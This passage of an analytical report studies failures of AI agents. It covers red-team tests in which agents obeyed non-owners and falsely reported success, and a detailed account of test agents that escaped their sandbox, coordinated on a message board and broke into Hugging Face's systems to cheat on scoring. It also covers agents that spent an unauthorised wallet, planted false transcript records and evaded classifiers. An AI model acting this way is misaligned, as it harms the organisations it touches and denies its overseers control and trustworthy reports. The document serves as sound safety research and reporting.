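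A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models and found that the majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, against 90.5 percent for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user who doesn't already know the law can't tell which one.

The highest published correlations between models' errors, 0.74 to 0.82, come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. So two people who both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the correlation therefore reflects events that nobody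 could have predicted.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, access to a chat server, and permission to run commands. Unlike the models in the earlier comparisons, these agents could delete files and email strangers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

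One researcher asked an agent owned by someone else to keep a secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After some searching, and with the researcher's approval but not the owner's, it wiped its whole local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the software and found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

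Reinstalling an email program is tedious, but it repairs the damage. Other damage would have been permanent if the data had been real. For example, a second agent refused to reveal a social security number, then handed over the entire email containing it when the request didn't mention the number. The false report about the secret also matters. An owner who believes a task has succeeded has no reason to look for damage, so such reports lengthen the response time.

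Most of these failures involved an agent obeying the wrong person. People started most of the agents' actions. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents rarely used their scheduling tools to pursue a goal unprompted, partly because the software was faulty. The study therefore provides more evidence about agents with weak access controls than about agents that escape supervision on their own initiative.

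Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and say they did not try to estimate how often. Their cases can't be used to calculate a rate because they didn't record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate one agent's owner before somebody succeeded. One success may be enough for an attacker with plenty of time, but it doesn't much help a company estimate how many of next year's customer emails will cause trouble.

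### Spread between agents

The experiment also included cases in which one agent influenced another. One agent had adopted a set of rules kept in a document that an outsider could edit. The outsider later added harmful rules, and the agent acted on them. It also sent the document to a second agent without being asked.

The same connections also carried warnings. When a researcher made the same suspicious request to two agents, one refused and the other complied. The first agent later read a summary of the other's work and pointed out the pattern, and the second agreed to stop complying with such requests. In another case, a researcher repeatedly tried to get an agent to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, but the agent refused every time. Refusals and warnings lower *q*, the chance that the next agent is affected.

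Agreement between agents can be misleading. Two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking for confirmation through one of those accounts. An impostor who controlled that account would have given both agents the same reassuring answer.

The AISI test produced a more surprising example, because the testers had not set the agents up to work together. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. AISI found that later agents discovered and used these.

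Such cases can't show whether a mistake usually grows or fades as it passes between agents. To measure that, an experimenter can plant a mistake and follow it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes this method for chains in which each agent works from the previous agent's answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims, check each one, and record whether false claims persist, multiply or disappear. Even modest correction helps in a simple chain. If each agent has a 10 percent chance of removing a given false claim, and no agent reintroduces it, about 43 percent of planted claims survive eight agents.

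A group whose members keep reading one another's work is harder to correct. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts such a group as failed when the share of agents that accept a false claim passes a set threshold and stays above it for several rounds. This can happen even if every agent corrects mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent that accepts the claim has a 20 percent chance of dropping it each round. For an agent that doesn't accept it, the chance of adopting it is half the share of agents that do. In a large group, acceptance settles at 60 percent, where 12 percent of all agents drop the claim each round and another 12 percent adopt it. The claim would die out only if agents had at least a 50 percent chance of dropping it each round.

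Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems remained limited. The *Agents of Chaos* cases appeared that same month, and AISI's agents shared accounts in July. In the intrusion at Hugging Face, agents also worked together during testing. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described the stability of multi-agent systems as a distinct concern for governance, which reflects researchers' priorities rather than evidence of more failures. None of the new cases comes from ordinary commercial use, so the February judgement about deployed systems largely stands, although the cases make it harder to dismiss the mechanisms as purely theoretical.

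### From a test to a frequency

A test can identify a cause because the experimenter controls the conditions. To turn its result into a frequency, someone also has to know how often those conditions occur in real use:

frequency = share of tasks that resemble the test × rate in the test

If agents behaved the same way in real tasks resembling AISI's exercise, the rate of 8.2 percent would imply about 0.8 incidents per million tasks if one task in 100,000 resembled the exercise, and 820 if one in 100 did. Repeating the exercise ten thousand times would make the 8.2 percent figure almost exact but would not narrow this thousandfold range. The calculation also leaves out harm from tasks unlike the test.

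Tests are even less informative about how much harm agents would cause. The simulated exercises had no victims, and the real targets in July turned the agents away. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the damage would have depended on how many people installed the software, what the code did on their computers, and how soon someone noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues can't find out what those people would have done, however many times they rerun the agent's decision.

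## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The maintainer in AISI's test refused the malicious code, so nobody learned how far those agents could have got. About two weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for its users, and stayed for two and a half days. Enough records survive to measure how fast the agents worked, how many took part and how far they reached.

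### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents got software packages from the same internal store.

The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. When an agent couldn't get in through the specified flaw, it often looked for another way to pass, although its instructions prohibited this.

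Hugging Face believed that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the case for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that the agents had already worked out the expected answers but thought a scorer would check how they had got them, so they mainly wanted clues about the scoring. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed without breaking into Hugging Face.

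| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in the shared store | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | An alert led staff to the test, but they decided not to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | After a second alert, OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it |
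| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | The next alert OpenAI lists came 11 days later |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
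| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion |

The alert of 27 June led staff to trace the activity to ExploitGym, and they saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board or its importance in early July, when they allowed the tests to resume. Knight Capital's failure to read 97 emails is a close precedent.

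The repair also failed quickly. OpenAI brought the rebuilt store online early on 6 July, and within 47 hours agents had found a different flaw and were back on the internet. The Slammer worm, which kept using the same port, could not have found another way in.

### Speed or numbers

Hugging Face recovered a log of the agents' commands from an outside computer that they had used as a base. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (all times here are UTC). That is 107.8 hours, so the average rate was

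17,613 ÷ 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour

or one every 22 seconds. The pace varied a lot. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 1,135 actions for 10 July, when the agents were mostly looking around, and 7,677 for 11 July, when they got in. On that day they averaged 320 an hour.

This rate is slow for an automated failure; Knight's faulty router made about 1,500 trades a second. If a skilled person can type a command and read the result in a minute, three people working round the clock could have matched the average rate, and six could have matched the rate on 11 July.

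The log covers only one outside computer, and the agents also worked elsewhere, so its count of their actions is a minimum. It also can't show how fast a single agent worked. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, which is an average of only about 25 recorded actions per agent. Most of the agents' transcripts run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agents did much more than the log includes.

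The agents' messages to each other are better evidence of how their numbers helped them. About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board, where the other agents using it could get them. At 04:38 the next morning, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data, and at 16:07 another agent ran its own commands there.

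Hundreds of agents began working on the problem in the eleven and a half hours between those two steps. If just 100 of them had divided the search perfectly, they would have done 1,150 hours of work, which would take one agent 48 days. The real saving was smaller because agents repeated each other's work. The agent that handed out much of the board's work noted "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning. The agent that succeeded might also have done so without the others.

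At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but could not identify it. The stoppage is a rough natural experiment on how much the number of agents mattered. The log for that day has 3,892 actions, about half as many as the day before, and there is no sign that the remaining agents had slowed down, which suggests that the number did matter. But the attack was also producing nothing useful about the scoring, which gave agents a reason to abandon it. The remaining agents still downloaded private source code on 13 July. Having many agents probably helped most in finding a way in, and less once they had found one.

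Speed also mattered, mainly because the agents lost little time when an attempt failed. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recorded actions failed. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* argues that the attack advanced because the agents could start the next attempt immediately, while human attackers have to use some of their limited hours on every dead end. The team of six in the comparison above could have kept up for a day, but someone would have had to pay them, and they might well have given up on the second day.

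All those failures also made the defenders' work harder. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the attack, but nobody put them together in time. Hugging Face later used AI to analyze the attack, which took hours instead of the days people would usually have needed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models refused to examine the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a model with published weights, which it could run on its own computers.

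### How it compares with a plant accident

In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and OpenAI, whose agents they were, did not know about the attack. OpenAI discovered the link after it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. By contrast, operators at the Surry nuclear plant know at once when their own plant loses power, and the Soviet government knew that its own reactor had exploded at Chernobyl even before it announced the accident.

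Uncertainty about the source of an attack can be dangerous in itself. Schneier (2026) says in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. OpenAI did not disclose its role until 21 July, so for five days after Hugging Face's announcement the public could not rule out a Chinese model.

The agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker (a machine that processes users' datasets) to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A reactor accident can take a similar time, as a burst pipe at the Surry nuclear plant would release radioactive material outside the plant after about 13 hours. So people had time to step in, if they had understood what was happening. Hugging Face shut the agents out 58 hours after internal data first leaked, and much of that time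 fell on a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI began stopping its tests more than eleven days after the agents regained internet access, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

OpenAI now uses AI to monitor its agents' written reasoning, and says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied, and detecting a new incident is much harder.

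A power station has a fence and a ten-mile planning zone around it, but the boundary around these agents was a set of permissions. The shared store was a gap in those permissions, and once the agents were through it, physical distance didn't limit them. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face workers and obtained credentials from dataset workers in four cloud regions.

The intrusion also affected companies and people outside OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents used a computer that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, someone's account on an unnamed storage service, and the credentials of Hugging Face users who had nothing to do with the test. JFrog, which makes the store's software, had to fix flaws that the agents had found. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform, and OpenAI found no effect on the storage service beyond the one account.

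People could undo nearly all of the damage to the systems themselves. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no tampering with its public models or software. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently all related to ExploitGym or a similar test. OpenAI rebuilt a whole cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

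However, one cleanup was not always enough. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's store and used it to regain administrator access. Copied information is even harder to deal with. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and put some private data on public pages, where other people might have copied it, although the agents had encrypted at least part of it.

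### What autonomy and connections each contributed

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They chose the target, looked for credentials and divided up the work themselves. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6 percent of them. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 percent took part in it.

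This corresponds to a *q* above 0.9 in the earlier model of spread. The figure doesn't apply to agents in general, since those on the board had mostly gone there looking for a way to cheat. About 95 percent of the agents involved also ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, so the failure was as much correlated as contagious.

The number of agents posting on the board doubled about every half hour at first, reaching 53 within three hours of the first message. Growth then slowed to give 76 members after six hours, whereas the earlier rate would have produced 1,200 before the next morning. Most of the rest arrived over the following days as OpenAI started new batches of agents, so the company's launch schedule set much of the pace.

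The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was out of bounds. They joined mainly because they expected it to help the group cheat. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, quotes three agents that considered telling a human, and reports that METR found no evidence that any of them tried. If 700 employees had taken part in a break-in, a single employee with doubts would probably have been enough to end it.

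Developers' choices partly determine how often agents behave this way. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings when the intended tools didn't work. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they were given the instructions and software that customers get. Most deployed agents may therefore be much less inclined to do this than the July agents were. That comparison comes from OpenAI alone, and it covers how often agents try to compromise such systems, not what they are capable of.

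Connections let the agents share information and reach more systems. Without the shared store, they would have had no obvious way to pool their discoveries. Without the exposed credentials, they would have needed their own accounts, and Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots when they tried to sign up. Their largest gain in access inside Hugging Face came from a single shared credential, which noze writes gave administrator access to several clusters because of a configuration mistake. This was an ordinary error that a careful audit could have found, although OpenAI describes Hugging Face's production systems as hardened.

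Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, concludes that the incident resulted from bad security and reveals little about AI. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but left them all connected to a component with network access, and security engineers have known for decades to expect a sandbox to fail. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise attributes the intrusion mainly to exposed credentials, but it considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new.

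Both are right about the remedies. But bad security usually becomes an intrusion only when somebody wants to break in, and no person at OpenAI did. The chance of such an intrusion is roughly

chance that agents look for a way in × chance that they find one

Halving either number halves the result, so the intrusion cannot be divided into a percentage caused by autonomy and a percentage caused by connections. Events in May show that access alone is not enough for such an intrusion. Agents on other tasks already had internet access and six exposed Hugging Face credentials. They used them to create a repository and relay web traffic, but OpenAI does not report that they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

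Of the two factors, access is easier to check. A company can list the credentials that open a system and revoke them. When Hugging Face did so on 13 July, the remaining agents were locked out, and some waited for the service to come back. This wasn't a severe test, though, because most of the attackers had stopped a day and a half earlier. Predicting whether an agent will try to get in is much harder, as AISI found when Mythos 5 sometimes broke an explicit rule.

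### How much the investigators could see

The main accounts come from the two companies involved, and each had an interest in how the incident was described. Wijk and colleagues come closest to providing an independent check. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. On the last visit they received a much fuller set of transcripts, and they estimate that they saw slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

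OpenAI set the dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or how badly the agents had compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings.

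The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, which agents had planted as small experiments. The investigators found no large-scale falsification, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

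Their account of who did what is therefore less certain than its precise numbers make it seem, and it keeps changing. Hugging Face's timeline in July mostly described a single agent, and the estimate of 700 came a month later. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used public evidence to identify many kinds of behaviour that nobody had reported before, including agents ignoring a warning from Hugging Face.

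## Incident collections and measurements of ordinary use

The Hugging Face intrusion left unusually good records, but a single case can't show how often agents misbehave. Calculating that rate requires dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use that produced them. Several organisations have published incident counts, but figures for the amount of use are much harder to find.

### METR's 44 cases

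As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The list excludes honest mistakes like the tennis club's demand to Ms Carter, although such errors are probably far more common than deliberate disobedience.

METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and kept those that looked most interesting in a quick review, so the count of 18 depends on METR's selection. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each developer publishes, so they can't be used to compare how often the two companies' agents misbehave.

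In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its limits and tried to avoid detection or hide what it had done. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, the list would probably have missed any agent that had erased the evidence. METR's conclusion is more convincing for its own tests, where it had the transcripts and did not have to rely on what a company had noticed.

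METR believes that most of the public cases happened in real use. The list therefore includes cases from both tests and real use, and nobody can calculate a rate for either from the total.

### OpenAI's reports and notices

After the intrusion, OpenAI began to search its records for similar behaviour. On 16 September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports of six cases. A month later there were 19, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

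In one case, during a test on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, it questioned whether it had permission to use the money. It decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and made a payment. OpenAI found out in September, more than two months later. The delay made little difference for a single payment, but an agent that paid every day could have made more than 60 payments in that time.

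In another case, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automatic grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks earlier training that rewarded cheating like this may explain the Hugging Face intrusion, because a model that gets credit for undetected cheating becomes more likely to cheat again.

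By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations that its agents had used their websites improperly during training and testing (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). That is far more than the 19 reports might suggest, and the number may well grow. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) describes a search through roughly 50 petabytes of data, and the company had earlier warned that its review could take months.

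These notices cover events that vary widely in seriousness. OpenAI said that a notice does not necessarily mean there was a security incident (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). On two SEC websites, its agents had read public information, and the company found no sign that they had used SEC credentials or changed anything. In a more serious case, agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, and OpenAI would not say whether the images identified real people (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face intrusion the worst case it has found, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

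Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such cases. According to CTech, Anthropic disclosed that its models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April.

### A wiki and an espionage campaign

DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI's agents made their first successful edit on 24 May 2026 and later wrote roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were taking timed tests that involved looking things up on the web, and used the wiki to pass one another answers, links and ways of escaping a sandbox. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, backup pages appeared. Visitors from OpenAI's network came to the site on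 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day.

The public learned of this only in September, after outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be written up in research publications. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied any pressure, but that denial does not cover executives.

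People planned the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, unlike the wiki takeover, which nobody had told the agents to carry out. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. By Anthropic's account, agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack. The attackers had told the agents that the work was legitimate security testing.

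The wiki is a case of unintended action, since autonomy allowed agents to do something no person had chosen. In the espionage campaign, which was misuse, autonomy let a few people do the work of many. Developers can reduce unintended action by training agents to respect limits. Protection against misuse also depends on recognising attackers and closing their accounts, because an agent that followed every instruction perfectly would be more useful to a spy.

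The number of incidents of each kind also depends on what counts as one incident. The wiki could count as one incident, 3,700 or 17,000. For misuse, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted since February 2024. Some of these networks ran scams or covert influence operations, which a person can do with an ordinary chatbot, so adding the 40 to METR's 44 would produce a meaningless total.

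### Incidents nobody has found

After the wiki became public, other people looked for similar traces and soon found them on at least 12 more websites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher to help one another with tasks. Other agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get public crime statistics from an FBI site. The research lab Transluce found an unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website, and activity on other government sites that it could not clearly trace to OpenAI.

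Outsiders can find only incidents that leave a public trace, such as an agent's edits to a wiki. They would usually miss an agent that quietly copied a private database. Their searches therefore probably found a larger share of the harmless cases than of the harmful ones.

Comparing two incomplete searches can give a rough idea of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose a company's own search finds 100 affected organisations, outsiders find 20, and five are on both lists. The company has found a quarter of the outsiders' cases. If it has also found a quarter of all cases, the total is about 400.

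The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but both would tend to find the most conspicuous cases. They would therefore overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate would be too low. Someone would also need to compare the lists name by name, which is difficult when a company's reports leave some victims unnamed.

Searching more also uncovers more incidents, even if agents behave no worse. The concentration of OpenAI's cases in May and June could reflect how its agents behaved in those months, or where its staff looked first. A company that searches hard and publishes everything will look worse than a competitor that does neither, which discourages both from searching.

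Even a complete list of incidents might not explain why they happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that existing databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. In the wallet case, that reasoning shows that the agent had doubts about its permission. Someone who saw only the payment might have concluded that the agent had misread its instructions and that clearer instructions would fix the problem. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and to give them to investigators on request. Their model is aviation, where formal reporting covers near misses as well as accidents.

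### How much people let agents do

Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator, such as the total number of tasks or actions agents performed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to describe ordinary use of agents. It draws on Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email.

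The median stretch of unattended work by Claude Code, from start to stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds that, across about 400,000 sessions, each user instruction led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. It excludes agents that run without a user in the session. These agents account for a substantial share of activity, and nobody is likely to be watching them.

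People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. In the interception model, this shift has a drawback, because an interruption often comes after the harmful action.

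People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. They appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8 percent of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take 80 irreversible ones. The single reviewer in the interception model could check all 80, so sorting actions by reversibility could make human review practical again.

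But Anthropic had to judge each tool call separately, and reversibility can depend on the sequence. If an agent deletes either a file or its only backup, the other copy remains, but if it deletes both, the loss is permanent. The 0.8 percent also doesn't measure how often agents cause harm, since most emails to customers are presumably fine.

Dividing METR's 44 incidents by Anthropic's million tool calls would not give a meaningful rate. The incidents involve several developers and include many tests, while the tool calls come from one developer's customers over a few months, and some were probably tests too. To calculate a meaningful rate, someone would have to look for harmful actions in the same records used for the total.

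### Replacing human approval with an automatic check

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code subscribers to approve actions one at a time. In the new default, auto mode, a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The change makes the agent more autonomous, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence that it also makes the agent safer.

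Users had been approving 97 percent of requests. To find out how carefully they read them, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and changed the text of one request into a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands past its classifier. Its published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
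| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89 percent. The careful reviewer in the interception model caught 95 percent. After 50 or more requests, the testers caught about 5 percent, the same as the model's reviewer who glances at everything.

Using both checks would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89 to 89.6 percent. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused six, or about 5 percent, which is well below their overall rate. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands.

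The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Someone protecting a company's customer database might do much better. The researchers also chose the dangerous commands used in the experiment, and a real agent's harmful actions may be less obvious to the classifier. Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward.

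Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These are percentages of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, which weakens the comparison. If the systems flag 1 percent of sessions in both groups, the rates are 6.3 and 2.4 per 10,000 sessions. But if they flag 3 percent of auto mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer, the auto mode rate becomes 7.2, higher than the manual rate. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

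The total harm also depends on how much more the agents do. In the experiment, the classifier let through about one eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so the number of actions would have to rise about eightfold to cancel the benefit. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, but this doesn't measure the total amount of work. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more code changes, which suggests that the number of actions rose by much less than eightfold.

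Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because people use an agent more when it stops asking questions. Even so, its experiment gives good reason to doubt that a person clicking "approve" provides much protection. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Lower average risk and shared faults

Incident rates are easier to calculate for driverless cars than for software agents, because there is much better data on how much the cars are used. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, publishes analyses of its own safety record and reports a far lower rate of injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but a large gap would remain even if the comparison were off by a fair amount.

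That same month, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around the police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026. The company said there were no collisions or injuries. Because Waymo's cars share software, a mistake by a few of them is a reason to suspect the rest, unlike a mistake by one human driver.

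Driverless cars can be safer on average than human drivers and still be at risk of a fleet-wide failure. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers would have 100 injury crashes a year and driverless cars have 20, but each year there is a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that makes many driverless cars crash at once. That fault would have to cause 8,000 injury crashes to cancel out, on average, the 80 that the cars prevent each year. The driverless cars are therefore very probably safer on average, even though a shared fault could cause more crashes in one day than all human drivers together ever have in a day.

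A good safety record for self-driving cars, like a record of past insurance losses, gives little information about the day a fault in their shared software appears. More miles help less than one might expect, because a thousand cars running the same software through the same kind of junction mostly repeat one test. Hundreds of millions of ordinary miles may not reveal a fault that appears only in an unusual situation, such as a particular layout of traffic cones. A software update can also introduce a fault that was not there during the earlier miles.

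A shared system is also easier to stop. An operator can halt a whole fleet with one decision, but no single decision can stop a million people from texting at the wheel. Halting the fleet is practical while passengers have other ways to travel, but it would be much harder if the fleet carried most of a city's commuters.

Auto mode likewise uses the same classifier for every user, so Anthropic can correct a weakness for everyone at once. Until it does, a command that gets past the classifier in one company's session will probably get past it in others. Human reviewers did worse than the classifier on average in Anthropic's experiment, but they don't all miss the same command at the same time.

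Software agents also lack a human baseline like the one that makes Waymo's comparison meaningful. Police and insurers have recorded car crashes for decades, but few companies record how often an employee deletes the wrong file or emails the wrong customer. So a company that replaces its staff with an agent may not be able to tell whether errors have become rarer, even if it logs every action the agent takes.

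## Law and official response across borders

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal that settled the dispute held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. International law on transboundary harm (harm in one country from an activity in another) grew out of disputes like this one, in which the source of the harm was easy to identify.

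### Harm through physical consequences

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted 19 articles on how states should prevent hazardous activities on their territory from causing harm in other countries. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), is written like a treaty, but states never made it one. Its main rule is that the "state of origin", where the activity takes place, must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The Commission's commentary treats this as a duty to take care, so a state that did what it reasonably could has met the duty even if an accident happens.

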